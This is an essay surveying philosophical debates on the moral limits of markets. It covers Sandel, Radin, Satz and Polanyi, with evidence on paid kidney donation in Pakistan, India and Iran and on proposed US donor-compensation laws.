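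A rooting interest in someone's death can't be all that is wrong with betting on it. A company that sells annuities gains when a customer dies early, and many of Khamenei's opponents hoped for his death without betting on it. Sandel's better argument concerns the purpose of a financial arrangement. *What Money Can't (Shouldn't) Buy* (2018) reprints a passage from his 2012 book, also called *What Money Can't Buy*, about companies that insure their workers' lives and collect the money themselves. Walmart took out policies on some 350,000 workers in the 1990s and offered a free $5,000 benefit to those who agreed. Sandel finds the practice distasteful even where workers consent, partly because it distorts the purpose of life insurance.

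By that standard an annuity is acceptable because it gives a retired person an income, while a bet on a stranger's death does nothing for the stranger. But defenders of prediction markets say the prices inform the public. For a similar reason, a US Department of Defense agency proposed a website in 2003 for bets on attacks and the deaths of leaders, hoping to learn about terrorist plots, according to SuperSummary's guide to Sandel's book.

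So an objection to death wagers remains after the test, but the test cannot show that the objection is correct. People may find the harmless $20 bet distasteful only out of a habit they learned from dangerous bets.

### Three claims about corruption

People who say that selling a good corrupts it may mean that the sale destroys the good, expresses too low a valuation of it, or changes people's attitudes over time. Panitch distinguishes similar claims and criticises each of them. The claims need different evidence, and one may be true even if the others are false.

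One can test whether a sale destroys a good by checking whether the buyer ends up with it. Sandel accepts that, by this test, sale destroys friendship but not kidneys. The claim that sale destroys a good also applies, to some extent, to goods that carry information. Sandel recalls that bookshops used to display books in their windows because someone in the shop thought them worth reading, and that publishers now pay for the space. A customer could check for the damage by asking the staff which books they would have chosen.

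Whether a sale expresses a low valuation depends on its terms and on what people take those terms to mean, not on the buyer's private feelings. The Baby M contract is fairly good evidence of such a valuation because, much like a product guarantee, it allowed the Sterns to refuse the baby if it was born abnormal, though they would have to support it financially. But a legislature could forbid such clauses and still allow the fee, and a critic would then have to show that the fee alone is demeaning. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who call this kind of complaint the semiotic objection, reply that the meaning of a payment is a convention that people can change.

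A critic also has to show that the lower valuation is mistaken, which Sandel admits is hard. If the proper way to value a good comes from a society's customs, the critic cannot object once the customs change, which was Walzer's difficulty. If it comes from the nature of pregnancy or parenthood, the critic must defend a view about nature that many people reject. Sandel prefers to argue by analogy. Most people oppose selling babies but accept selling sperm, for which one sperm bank offered Harvard students $35 a specimen. Sandel decides that paid surrogacy is wrong because it treats procreation as a product, and then begins to doubt that men should sell sperm either. But someone confident that sperm sales are harmless could just as well use the analogy to conclude that surrogacy is harmless too.

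The claim about attitudes is the most clearly empirical. The best evidence would come from comparing similar places with and without a market, before and after it opened, and would include people who never traded in it. Panitch observes that thousands of years of sex work have not stopped people from valuing intimacy with a partner, and that paid surrogacy has not led society to regard motherhood like baking or driving a bus. These examples count against the more alarming predictions, but they cannot rule out a smaller change, since nobody knows what attitudes would have been without these markets. Experiments on payment and motivation test a narrower version of the claim. In *Keeping Markets in Their Place*, a reply to his critics, Sandel accepts that the matter is partly empirical, but adds that no experiment can show whether the attitudes that payment displaces were worth keeping.

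### Satz's reply, and what Sandel and Anderson can answer

Satz argued against Sandel in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*. Apart from a few goods such as friendship, she sees no close connection between selling a thing and valuing it in a particular way. A person can think of food as a basic human need and still buy spaghetti, and a paid carer can love the children in her care. As with the Bible in her earlier example, the buyer and seller need not agree on what the thing is worth beyond its price.

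She adds that a sale shouldn't necessarily be forbidden even when it does express an inferior valuation. Buying a ready-made wedding toast or giving cash as a present may be boorish, but a liberal society gives people "the right to be crude". Sandel can accept that, because in his lectures he explicitly separates the question of whether a sale is wrong from the question of whether the law should ban it. He suggests, for instance, that courts might simply refuse to enforce surrogacy contracts.

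Satz suspects that people who oppose kidney markets are really moved by inequality. She cites a chain of kidney transplants that linked 60 people, in which donors gave kidneys to strangers so that their own relatives would receive one. People who oppose kidney markets accept such chains, and she thinks this is because money cannot buy a place in one. But nobody in a chain is paid for a kidney either, so the example fits the corruption objection just as well. Agmon imagines a government scheme that pays sellers a fixed price and gives the kidneys to patients by need. This scheme would separate the two explanations, because people who accept the chain but reject the scheme must have some objection besides the advantage that a market gives the rich.

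Sandel replies that fairness is as disputed as the proper valuation of goods, so Satz's approach gives no firmer guidance. This is only partly convincing, because a state that enforces contracts has to take some view of what makes them fair, but it may be able to manage without a view about the purpose of pregnancy. Sandel is more convincing when he says that their real disagreement is about whether politics should avoid views of the latter kind. He thinks that avoiding them has impoverished public debate.

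Anderson's answer is easier for a liberal to accept. She defines freedom as access to a wide range of significant options for expressing different valuations, and argues that a market can remove some of those options. Sandel's lectures open with an example of this. Christopher Hill, the historian and Master of Balliol, remembered a student who left him a five-pound tip at the end of term. If tipping became usual, a student who wrote a warm letter and enclosed no money would look stingy. Even if the tipper and the tutor disagreed entirely about what the five pounds meant, as Satz says they may, the letter-writer would have lost a way of saying thank you.

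This reply doesn't require the state to declare that letters are nobler than tips, though somebody must still judge which options are significant. Its weakness is that it depends on the claim about changing attitudes. That claim is plausible for tipping, and for doctors whose patients can no longer tell whether a treatment is for their health or the firm's profit. For surrogacy, paying some women to carry children would have to make it harder for other women to value pregnancy as they wish, and Panitch sees little sign of that. A ban also removes options from couples who cannot carry a child and from women willing to do it for pay, so Anderson would have to show that the market deprives other people of more.

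## Radin on personhood and things that may be given but not sold

Like Anderson, Margaret Jane Radin worries about how a market affects people who never trade in it, but she starts with what owners would lose by parting with their things. She set out her view in two articles and then in a book, *Contested Commodities* (1996), which Bertrand, in *Beyond Commodification* (2018), calls a landmark in the study of disputed markets.

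### The wearer's ring and the jeweller's

In *Property and Personhood*, Radin (1982) compares two thefts. If a thief takes a wedding ring from a jeweller's shop, the insurance payment covers the jeweller's loss. If a thief takes one from a happily married wearer, the payment can only buy a different ring, and perhaps no sum would be enough. Radin calls the wearer's ring personal property and the jeweller's fungible property. She distinguishes them by asking whether a replacement would relieve the pain of the loss.

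Whether property is personal or fungible depends on the owner's relation to it, so the same object can change category. A wedding ring is fungible to the jeweller, becomes personal to the wearer at some point after the wedding, and may become fungible again after a bitter divorce. Radin says much the same of blood, hair and kidneys, which are as personal as anything can be while in the body but can become commodities once they leave it.

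Radin does not think that every strong attachment to a thing makes it personal property. A shoe fetishist may grieve for a lost shoe as much as a widow for her ring, but Radin would not give the shoe special protection, because she thinks the attachment is bad. She says the same of a tycoon's attachment to his empire. Without such a limit, "personal" would only mean that somebody wants a thing very much. In 1982 she drew the line by appealing to an "objective moral consensus" about healthy and unhealthy attachments, and critics have focused on that appeal ever since.

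Owners may usually sell their personal property. Schnably (1993) explains in *Property and Pragmatism* that Radin would let people sell heirlooms and family homes. She mainly wants the law to protect such things more strongly, for example by requiring the state to have a better reason for taking somebody's home than for taking land held as an investment. A ban on selling personal property would need a further argument.

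### Giving without selling

Radin made that argument in *Market-Inalienability* (Radin, 1987; reprinted in full in Richard Epstein's anthology *Contract*, 2000). She calls things market-inalienable if people may give them away but not sell them, as with kidneys. She contrasts these with votes, which citizens may not transfer at all, and with heroin, which lawmakers ban because they consider it an evil.

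Radin argues that payment matters because a gift of something personal belongs to a relationship with the recipient, or creates one, while a sale treats the thing as detachable from the seller and equivalent to anything else at the same price. This explanation fits a woman who gives her brother a kidney better than it fits a blood donor, who will never learn who received the blood.

### Why the description matters

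Radin's main opponent is a view she calls universal commodification. It holds that people own everything they value, that all of it has a price, and that they should be free to trade it. She admits this is a caricature, but she thinks the legal economist Richard Posner comes close to it. Posner wrote that preventing rape protects the marriage market and, more generally, property rights in women's persons. On that description, a woman's bodily integrity is an object she owns, and rape is a kind of theft.

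Radin objects to Posner's analysis of rape even though it supports punishing rape. She accepts that analysts who think this way may set the cost to the victim too low, but she thinks describing rape in terms of costs and benefits would be wrong even if the figures were right. Weighing the victim's costs against the rapist's benefits assumes that rape does the rapist good, and it makes the prohibition depend on which number is larger. The description also treats bodily integrity as something a woman has, not as part of who she is, which makes its loss easier to accept.

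Nobody has sold anything in this example, but Radin uses labour to explain how the language alone could hurt people. Workers who come to see their labour as a commodity separate their working lives from their sense of themselves. Workers who resist this view feel that people who hold it fail to see them as whole persons. Radin's definition of commodification covers monetary cost-benefit analysis, even where no sale is expected.

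Radin also rejects the opposite extreme of abolishing all markets, which she associates with Marx, because goods such as nuts and bolts are much the same whether or not anyone sells them.

### The double bind

Suppose a woman with children and no savings wants to sell sex. If the law forbids it, she either stays poor or sells illegally and risks arrest and violence. If the law permits it, it may confirm that poor women's bodies are among the things richer people can buy. Radin calls this the double bind. She adds that the people who gain most from a ban may be comfortable enough to worry about the general quality of life, while the would-be seller goes without the money.

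Radin calls the question of whether poverty is coercion a red herring, because a ban leaves the seller just as poor whatever the answer. So it doesn't help to say, as Walzer does of desperate exchanges, that such a seller has no real choice. She thinks the real remedy is to redistribute wealth and power, but a society still needs rules in the meantime. Courts, for instance, award money for pain and for the loss of a spouse, which puts a price on things Radin would prefer not to price. According to Schnably, she would keep these awards for now, since abolishing them without other help would be unfair to the injured.

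What Radin calls the domino theory holds that once some people sell a good, nobody can have it in its unsold form. A ban is easier to justify if this is true of the good in question. On this argument, if blood has a price of $50 a pint, a donor gives a stranger only the equivalent of $50, not life or health. People who dislike the market could not then escape its effects by staying out of it. But Radin doubts that the theory holds in general, because many people love homes and jobs that have a market price. She would estimate the danger separately for each good.

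### Work, housing and sex as middle cases

Radin thinks the best available answer is often incomplete commodification, in which people may sell a thing but the law restricts the market in it. The sale keeps a meaning for the participants that the price doesn't capture, and society recognises that meaning through regulation. A teacher may work for a salary and also care about the pupils, a mixture of payment and care that Zelizer has studied in families. Walzer justified restrictions on the labour market, such as the minimum wage, by the desperation of workers. Radin's theory gives a reason to regulate well-paid work too, since it may be part of who the workers are.

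Rented housing resembles the case of the ring, because the tenant lives in the flat while the landlord usually holds it as an investment. Radin therefore defends rent control, and her theory also supports rules that let well-behaved tenants stay indefinitely. In *Trading in Controversy*, Duxbury (1997) objects that few people will want to be landlords if the law holds rents below what they find profitable. The law would then protect people who already have a home but harm those looking for one. *Subterranean Commodification*, a history of Vancouver's informal basement flats, applies Radin's ideas to a similar conflict. A city that legalises such flats has to weigh living standards against affordability, since a strict standard may deprive tenants of the only home they can afford.

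Radin would also let women sell sex without committing a crime, but she would ban pimping, recruitment and probably advertising, and courts would not enforce the contracts. She fears that billboards and training agencies would change how everybody thinks about sex. These restrictions may hurt the women she wants to help, because a woman who can't advertise or use an agency may find it harder to choose her customers.

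### Baby-selling

Radin rejects this compromise for babies. Unlike an adult who chooses to sell sex, a baby has no choice in the sale. Buyers would also pay more for some babies than others, which would put a price on a baby's sex, eye colour and predicted intelligence.

In passages from *Contested Commodities* that Duxbury quotes, Radin imagines a market in which "good" babies cost $10,000 and "medium-grade" babies $8,000. Children would anxiously compare themselves with the better grade. Parents who had never thought of selling a child would know how much money they were forgoing. If wealth decided who got a baby, people could say that a couple valued theirs as much as a Volvo but not as much as a Mercedes.

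Radin does not think that baby-selling is wrong because it resembles slavery. Unlike slave owners, who want to use people, adoptive parents want to raise a child. The resemblance would also make it hard to explain why parents may give a child up for adoption, since nobody may give a person into slavery. She concludes that people fear the transfer of children only when market language comes with it.

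Boudreaux, who supports such a market, describes it as a sale of parental rights. *A Modest Proposal to Deregulate Infant Adoptions* would let pregnant women and new mothers sell these rights to adoptive parents at an agreed price. Radin later wrote, in *From Babyselling to Boilerplate* (Radin, 2017), that "purchased adoption" was the more accurate name. Like Satz's reply about surrogacy, describing the sale as one of parental rights answers the complaint about owning a child, but not Radin's worry about price lists, because the rights to one baby could still cost more than the rights to another.

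Radin was more hesitant about surrogacy. In 1987 she preferred to let women carry a child for others without a fee, perhaps with their expenses covered. Her second choice was to allow payment but never force a surrogate who changed her mind to give up the baby. She thought a domino effect was less likely here than with baby-selling, because many fathers value a genetic link to their children for reasons unrelated to money. This argument is awkward, since she also suspected that inequality between the sexes had produced the high value placed on men's genetic lines.

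### Whose idea of a person?

All these judgements require some view of what it takes to flourish as a person. Schnably argues that people disagree about this, even when it comes to the home, which ought to be Radin's safest example. In the 1920s Palos Verdes, a suburb of Los Angeles, required houses in a Mexican style while its restrictive covenants kept out Mexican Americans. Feminists have described the private home as a place where men dominate women. Some critics of surrogacy fear that it extends men's power over women, and others fear that it undermines the traditional family. The two groups may support the same ban while disagreeing about almost everything else that concerns women.

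Schnably also finds the appeal to consensus circular, because the law helped to create the attachments it would be protecting. After the Second World War, federal money encouraged Americans to move to the suburbs. If judges give the home special protection because people are attached to it, they strengthen the attachment and make alternatives less likely.

Radin replied that she had deliberately avoided the word "consensus" since 1982. Schnably answered that her judgement about the home had not changed in substance, and he seems right that new wording does not supply the missing justification. Duxbury found the same problem in her 1996 book, where a passage that begins with what Radin believes ends with "our deepest understanding of what it is to be human".

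Radin could give up the claim to speak for everyone and argue that her idea of a person is better than Posner's, as Anderson and Sandel do for their views of value. But she would then need to explain why people who reject her idea should lose the right to sell. The double bind does not depend on her idea of a person, at least for the seller, since almost anyone can see that a ban may leave a poor woman poorer.

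### Does market language spread?

Duxbury uses Radin's own example of a wedding ring against her. He knows his ring has a monetary value but doesn't value it in those terms. He thinks parents could likewise know the price of babies without thinking of their children in terms of it. Radin already accepts this about homes and jobs. She could reply that a child, unlike a ring, can learn what price it would sell for and be hurt by knowing. That makes babies her strongest case, but the harm is still a prediction. One could partly test it by asking children born through fertility treatment whether the clinic's bill has affected how they see themselves. The test would only be partial because the bill does not depend on the children's looks.

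The economist Kenneth Arrow reviewed Radin's book in *Invaluable Goods* (Arrow, 1997). He found it empirically unclear how the way people talk affects what they do, and warned that acting on Radin's fear could limit freedom. He also doubted that the state would judge which goods are deeply personal any better than individuals in a market. His doubt about the evidence applies only to part of her view, because if calling rape a theft of property insults the victim, it does so whether or not it changes anyone's behavior.

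Even where market language has the effect Radin describes, that effect may not justify a ban. She imagines a hospital asking grieving parents for their brain-dead child's heart to save a newborn. If hearts sell for $50,000, she says, donating one can seem like handing over $50,000, and a pure act of caring is no longer possible. Duxbury agrees that the parents lose something but thinks the loss is worth bearing if payment saves more lives. That depends on whether payment would increase the supply of hearts, and he concedes that people who now give blood might stop if others could sell it.

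In *Interview with Margaret Jane Radin* (Geddes and Radin, 2003), Radin said she suspected that commodification could grow but hardly ever shrink. Her example was a country that refuses to patent life forms and so loses its biotechnology industry to countries that grant the patents. This is a plausible account of how markets spread, but the mechanism is competition between countries and has little to do with the way people talk. She added that commodification was "not monolithic", and that even a corporation has its own culture.

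### Rights in the small print

In the 2017 essay, Radin rejected both Walzer's account of desperate exchanges and Sandel's account of corruption, and extended market-inalienability to legal rights. Firms routinely use standard contracts that waive their customers' rights. For example, a person who clicks "I agree" to open an account may give up the right to sue in court. Radin argued that this makes some basic rights tradable when they should stay permanently in the care of the political community.

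This stretches Radin's original idea. A customer who gave up the right to sue for nothing would be no better off than one who got a discount for it, so payment cannot be the main problem. In 1987 she had distinguished rights that nobody may sell from rights that nobody may waive. The rights in the small print seem to belong to the second group, so they are more like votes, which nobody may give away, than kidneys, which people may donate but not sell.

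## Satz on noxious markets

Radin's double bind arises because many sellers are poor, and banning a sale does not make them richer. Satz (2010), in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, builds a theory around this kind of weak position. She focuses on people's condition when they enter a market and what the market does to them, and gives little weight to what the goods mean. She calls a market noxious if it does badly enough on one or more of four parameters.

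### The four parameters

Weak agency and vulnerability describe people as they enter the market. The two kinds of harm describe the results.

- Weak agency: somebody lacks important information, or depends on another person to make the deal. A woman who has never been pregnant, for example, may not be able to predict how she will feel about giving up a baby.
- Vulnerability: one side needs the deal so badly that it will accept almost any terms. A destitute man who sells his land for a tenth of its value may be better off for the sale, but nobody with a decent alternative would have agreed to it.
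- Extreme harm to individuals: the market leaves somebody below a minimum level of well-being, or without a minimum of control over their own life.
- Extreme harm to society: the market makes it harder for people to deal with one another as equals, for instance by producing adults too poorly educated to claim their rights.

*Noxious Markets*, the central chapter of Satz's book, explains that a high score on one parameter can be enough to make a market noxious, but the parameters often interact. During a famine in Bangladesh, the price of rice rose beyond what poor households could afford. Richer households, which collected rice from their tenants as rent, had enough to eat and a surplus to sell. The market therefore increased the existing inequality between them.

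A market in any good can be noxious in some circumstances. People object to "blood diamonds" because the sales pay for civil wars and the victims have no say in the sales, not because of what diamonds mean. Satz also finds some noxious features in the credit derivatives that banks traded before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could pass on the risk of a loan within weeks had little reason to care whether the borrower could repay it.

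### Equal standing

Anderson and Sandel object to markets that express too low a valuation of a good. Satz thinks noxious markets mainly damage relations between people. For her, two people have equal standing if each can make claims on the other without begging or asking permission. Equal standing requires both legal rights and certain goods that money cannot replace.

Education is her clearest example. Suppose a woman never went to school, and the state offers her a large sum to make up for it. She may prefer the cash to lessons, but the money won't help her read a ballot paper or follow the evidence on a jury. Satz therefore wants schooling to be compulsory and available to children whatever their parents earn. She draws on the British social theorist T. H. Marshall, who held that full citizenship includes rights to education, health care and a decent income. She doesn't think selling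 lessons corrupts them, so she can accept private schools as long as they don't create a privileged caste.

The same idea explains why Satz would restrict some sales even among people who are well off and well informed. She treats the Titanic as a market in safety, where passengers could buy cheaper tickets without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. Even if everybody understood the risk and could afford first class, she would still guarantee every passenger a place. Otherwise employers could order their staff to travel on the cheapest tickets, and if the ship sank, somebody would have to push those passengers out of the boats. The rule sets a minimum level of safety, and the shipping line could still sell better cabins to richer people.

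Satz would ban a noxious market outright mainly where the trade itself is incompatible with equal standing, as with votes and voluntary slavery. Otherwise, if buyers lack information, the state can supply it, and if sellers are desperate, it can redistribute income or offer them another source of help. A ban may also fail, as it often does with heroin, and leave a worse illegal market.

### Selling a kidney

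Satz examines kidney sales in the most detail. Almost every country forbids them, although many patients die waiting for a transplant. Much of the evidence about sellers comes from places where the trade was illegal or barely regulated.

Surveys show that kidney sellers are vulnerable. *A socioeconomic survey of kidney vendors in Pakistan* (Naqvi, Ali and colleagues, 2007) is based on interviews with 239 sellers in a farming district of Punjab. Two thirds were bonded labourers, who work for a landlord to pay off a debt, and 45 of the 239 were repaying money that a father, uncle or grandfather had borrowed. Those who reported an income averaged about $15 a month. In Chennai, India, 96 percent of the 305 sellers interviewed by Madhav Goyal and colleagues had sold to pay off debts, according to *Selling a Kidney to Escape Desperate Poverty Does Not Suceed* (2002).

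Many sellers also had weak agency. Most of those in Chennai were women, and some sold because their husbands forced them. Satz notes that relatives were present at most of the interviews with women, so others may have kept quiet about such pressure. The Pakistani sellers agreed to an average price of $1,737 but received $1,377 after undisclosed deductions for travel and hospital costs. *The broker also told me that I will not have problems* (Shrestha, Adhikari and colleagues, 2022) takes its title from a seller in Nepal whose broker said that people can survive on one kidney. They usually can, but a labourer without clean water or health insurance is in serious trouble if the remaining kidney fails.

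The sellers fared poorly. In Chennai, 216 of the 292 people who had sold to clear their debts were still in debt, and average family income had fallen from $660 to $420. Satz reports that 86 percent said their health had got markedly worse and 79 percent would not recommend selling. In Pakistan, 236 of the 239 said they were weaker or ill, 204 saw no economic improvement, and only 10 said they had paid off their debt. *Why do people sell their kidneys?* (Shrestha, Sringernyuang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 15 qualitative studies from around the world and gives a more mixed picture. The money helped families with debts and other urgent needs, but some of it went on motorbikes, mobile phones and televisions.

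In Pakistan, the average payment was slightly larger than the average debt and worth more than seven years of income. Naqvi and colleagues explain that the money still did not cover everything, since many sellers also had to pay for weddings, houses or small businesses. Selling a kidney also does not raise the wage that led the family to borrow.

Neither survey proves that selling made people poorer, because neither compared the sellers with equally indebted neighbours who kept both kidneys and may have fared just as badly. The health findings rest on the sellers' own accounts, and the sellers in Pakistan came forward to a team travelling with a television crew, which may have attracted people with a grievance. The surveys are better evidence that the sales failed in their purpose, since nearly everyone sold to get out of debt and most were still in debt.

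As for harm to society, kidneys tend to pass from poor people to rich ones. Two thirds of the roughly 2,000 transplants a year in Pakistan went to foreigners. Satz finds this disturbing, but she admits that poor people already do dangerous work, such as mining, that benefits richer people. On agency, she concedes that relatives who donate a kidney for nothing may also be under pressure and know little about the risks. Neither parameter shows what is wrong with payment in particular.

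### A legal market in Iran

Iran has had a legal, state-run system of paid kidney donation since 1988, so it is a better guide to what regulation can do. *Kidneys for Sale?* (Ambagtsheer, Columb and colleagues, 2022) notes that Iran is the only country that reports having eliminated its waiting list.

Iranian donors also seem less unhappy than the sellers in Chennai. *A fair exchange*, an article in favour of compensating donors in England, cites a study of 60 Iranian donors in which 78 percent were satisfied and 22 percent had regrets. Payment is not obviously the cause of those regrets. *Living Kidney Donation*, a review of donors' later lives, reports that 24 percent of donors in a German study had some form of regret, though less than 1 percent did in a Swedish one.

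*Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation* states that 60 percent of paid Iranian donors report bad health afterwards, and suggests that follow-up care is lacking. Legalisation has not made the donors prosperous either. *Reasons for Renal Donation among Living Unrelated Renal Donors in Khuzestan Province* cites a study of 300 donors in which 43 percent had mainly financial motives and another 40 percent had mainly financial motives with some altruism.

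### What regulation could repair

Satz scores five ways of obtaining kidneys on her parameters. The table simplifies her results.

| Method | Weak agency | Vulnerability | Harm to individuals | Harmful social inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | Yes, but informed consent could reduce it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competing sellers, with the state as the only buyer | Yes, but informed consent could reduce it | Yes | Yes | No |
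| Payment for a kidney taken after death | No | No, unless somebody gains by hastening the death | No | No |
| Exchange between incompatible donor-patient pairs | Possible | No | No | No |
| Unpaid donation | Possible | No | No | No |

A state that buys kidneys and distributes them by need removes rich patients' advantage, but the sellers are still poor. Satz suggests other remedies, such as classes about the risks, guaranteed follow-up care and a replacement kidney for any seller who needs one. These would work better in a rich country than in one that cannot inspect its hospitals.

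The U.S. Congress is considering a scheme of this sort, the *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), which would give a tax credit to people who donate a kidney to a stranger. PolicyRisk reports that the credit would be $10,000 a year for five years, for kidneys removed from 2027 to 2036, and that the bill states the credit is not a banned organ payment. Donors who owe less tax than the credit would receive the difference as a cheque, according to Hawaii Business' *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Prevent Kidney Deaths by Compensating Donors*. When its sponsors first introduced the bill in August 2024, they intended the kidneys for patients who had waited longest, as DocWire News' *End Kidney Deaths Act Introduced in Congress* (2024) reported. Nearly 97,000 people were then on the waiting list.

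The current bill went to two House committees in April 2025, according to the bill tracker LegiScan. Saving Lives of Kidney Failure Patients' *Update on the End Kidney Deaths Act* (2026) reported that campaigners had counted 60 House cosponsors by March 2026.

Like Agmon's imaginary government scheme, the bill fixes the price and gives rich patients no advantage. It also spreads the money over five years, which makes the operation a poor way to pay an urgent debt. But $50,000 will always tempt a cleaner more than a surgeon, so the bill reduces the problem of vulnerability without removing it.

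Other American proposals would protect donors from losing money without rewarding them. A separate House bill would refund up to $5,000 of their travel costs, lost wages and other expenses, according to congress.wiki (2025). In early December 2026 the PKD Foundation (2026), a kidney disease charity, announced that the Senate had unanimously passed the Living Donor Protection Act, which deals with donors' insurance and medical leave. On 3 December, however, the official record did not yet list the vote (EconoTimes, *GPO Record Lists No Senate Passage Action for Living Donor Bill*, 2026). Neither measure gives a poor person a financial reason to donate, so Satz's worries about vulnerability hardly arise.

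### Children at work

Agency in child labour is weak by definition, because children have not yet developed the abilities they would need to judge a job offer, and their parents usually decide for them. Teaching cannot solve this problem for a six-year-old, though a class on the risks of surgery may help an adult decide whether to sell a kidney. Even loving parents can decide badly, especially if nobody they know ever went to school, and the child bears much of the harm later, as an adult.

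Satz finds that child labour can score high on the other three parameters too, but she opposes an immediate ban on all of it. She would prohibit bondage, prostitution and the use of child soldiers everywhere, because these disregard a child's most basic interests. She fears that banning factory work immediately could push some children into something worse. She would tolerate some work for now if the children also went to school, and she cites a Mexican programme that pays mothers whose children attend. She asks only that work respect a child's basic interests, because a family required always to do what was best for one child could never ask that child to help.

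Poverty does not fully explain why children miss school. Satz compares two Indian states with similar levels of poverty. In Kerala, 98 percent of rural girls aged twelve to fourteen had attended school at some time, compared with 32 percent in Uttar Pradesh.

### Taking away the best option

Banning a sale because the seller is desperate may take away that person's best option. The Pakistani survey supports this objection. Although almost all the sellers said their health had suffered, 83 of the 239 would encourage a relative to sell a kidney, and 75 of those 83 were bonded labourers. They knew what the operation was like, so one cannot dismiss their view as ignorance. Naqvi and colleagues explain that these families saw no other way to pay their debts or to save a son or daughter from bondage.

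Satz can agree that a ban might be a mistake here, since her theory lets the state act against the bondage instead. That is a good answer where the state is able and willing to do so. Where it isn't, a ban leaves the labourer still in debt, with one less way to pay.

Her more original reply is that one person's freedom to sell can reduce someone else's options. When many families send their children to work, employers can pay adults less, and parents who wanted to keep their children in school may no longer be able to afford it. Satz says only that a general ban might raise adult wages enough to make the children's work unnecessary, because nobody knows how often this would happen.

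Satz makes a similar argument about kidneys. Suppose two neighbours each ask a moneylender for $500, and he has only $500 to lend. If nobody sells kidneys, he has no reason to prefer either of them. Once selling is common, he will prefer the neighbour who would sell a kidney to repay him. The other must then pay more interest or go without, so the market leaves her worse off even though she takes no part in it.

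There is some evidence that lenders behave this way. Satz cites the anthropologist Lawrence Cohen, who found that creditors in parts of India put more pressure on debtors where kidney selling was common. In Pakistan, 12 of the 239 sellers said their landlords had coerced them into selling to repay a debt. But the argument depends on lenders having a roughly fixed amount to lend. If safer loans attracted more money, the neighbour who refused might be no worse off.

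Satz also concedes that many harmless markets have this kind of effect. When city people buy second homes in a village, prices rise and some local families can no longer afford a first one. She therefore has to explain why kidneys are different. In a passage quoted in notes from Pomona College, she argued that a person's relationship to their body deserves "special protection against the effects of market forces". In *The Moral Limits of Markets*, Satz (2008) wrote that the strongest argument against kidney markets is their effect on people who do not want to sell. In her book two years later, she was more tentative, because a ban also harms the patient who dies for lack of a kidney.

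Satz says her theory does not rest mainly on the special nature of particular goods, so her appeal to the body is awkward. It brings her close to Radin, who thought some things too personal to treat as interchangeable with money.

### Scores without a threshold

Satz never says how vulnerable or ignorant a seller must be before a market becomes noxious. *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* (2013) describes her parameters as rough guidelines for refining intuitions, not as necessary or sufficient conditions. She accepts that the parameters are matters of degree and that reasonable people will weigh them differently.

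This makes some cases hard to settle. A kidney sale in a good hospital, with lifelong care for the seller, might score lower than an ordinary job in a dangerous mine. Anyone who would forbid the sale but permit the job needs a reason other than the scores. Satz seems prepared to follow the scores, since she says that a kidney market becomes more acceptable as regulation addresses her concerns.

Some markets that people find wrong may score low on all of Satz's criteria for noxious markets. Her examples include the sale of a supermodel's eggs or a Nobel laureate's sperm. The seller may be rich and well informed, and the child may do well. She replies that her criteria rest on values that citizens with different moral outlooks can share, such as preventing extreme harm. That is a good reason not to base a law on the objection to these sales, but it doesn't show that the objection is mistaken.

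Votes are a harder case for Satz, because she is sure that nobody should sell them. Her first reason is that poor people would sell their votes and rich people would gain too much power. That reason would lose most of its force if everybody had the same income. She also suggests that voting is a way of deliberating together about the common good, so a market would wrongly treat citizens as consumers. This second reason would still apply if incomes were equal, but it depends on what a vote is for, which is the kind of argument Walzer made.

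Satz makes a similar concession about cinema queues. She says many Americans would dislike people selling places in line, even if it left their own position unchanged, because waiting one's turn has come to symbolise equality. Whether a sale insults someone's standing therefore depends partly on what people take it to mean. Satz still needs less agreement about meanings than Walzer does, because she appeals to them only where a sale affects people's standing as equals. She can leave the meaning of diamonds or pregnancy open.

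## Polanyi on labour, land and money as fictitious commodities

Satz judges markets one at a time, whereas the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi thought the worst damage came from joining them into a single system. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he tried to explain how the fairly peaceful Europe of the nineteenth century had ended in depression, fascism and world war. He blamed an attempt, begun in England in the 1830s, to let prices alone direct the whole economy.

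### Three things that nobody made to sell

Polanyi defines a commodity as something produced for sale on a market, which is narrower than the usual definition of anything people buy and sell. Labour fails his definition because it is part of a person's life, and parents do not raise children in order to supply employers. Land is another name for nature, which nobody produced. Money is a token of purchasing power that banks and governments create. Polanyi calls all three fictitious commodities because they are traded on real markets as if they had been produced for sale.

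Polanyi traces the fiction that labour, land and money are commodities to expensive machines. In the older wool trade, a merchant handed out wool for cottagers to process at home and lost little if they stopped for a month. A mill full of specialised machinery lost money whenever it stood idle, so its owner had to be sure of getting workers, materials and credit. In a commercial society, that meant all of them had to be for sale.

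If people stop buying umbrellas, the price falls, manufacturers make fewer, and the unsold ones can be stored in a warehouse. Nobody can store an unsold week of work, and the worker still has to eat. This is true whether the buyer of labour is a mill or one of the new marketplaces where software hires people. If price alone decides how land is used, an owner may pollute a river because it is profitable, and no manufacturer can make another river when clean water becomes scarce.

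Polanyi argued that leaving money to the market harms business itself. He had in mind the gold standard, which tied a country's money supply to its gold. When money ran short, prices fell but manufacturers' debts stayed the same, so sound firms went bankrupt. He compared shortages and gluts of money to the droughts and floods that ruined earlier societies.

In *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi*, Hodgson cites Polanyi's definition of a commodity as an example of his book's lack of rigour. If anything sold but not produced for sale is a fictitious commodity, the category is too broad. It would include a jumper that a grandmother knitted for a child and a charity shop sold years later, though the sale harms no one. Polanyi's argument therefore has to rest on what happens to labour, land and money when price governs them, and on every industry's need for them.

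### Economies inside societies

Polanyi argues that in most earlier societies the economy was embedded in social life, meaning that kinship, custom, religion and law determined who worked and who ate. His main example is the Trobriand Islands in the western Pacific. A man there gave the best of his crop to his sister's household, while his wife's relatives provided for his own. His direct reward was little more than a good reputation. Polanyi calls this principle reciprocity. Coastal villages also gave fish to inland partners, who gave them breadfruit in return. Under his other principle, redistribution, village headmen delivered much of the harvest to a chief, who stored it and handed it out at feasts.

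Polanyi claims that no earlier society had let markets control its labour and land. England had busy markets in cloth and grain for centuries, but guilds limited the number of apprentices, and a statute of 1563 required officials to set wages every year. A self-regulating market reverses the old order, because a family's work, home and food depend on prices, and the rest of society has to adapt to them.

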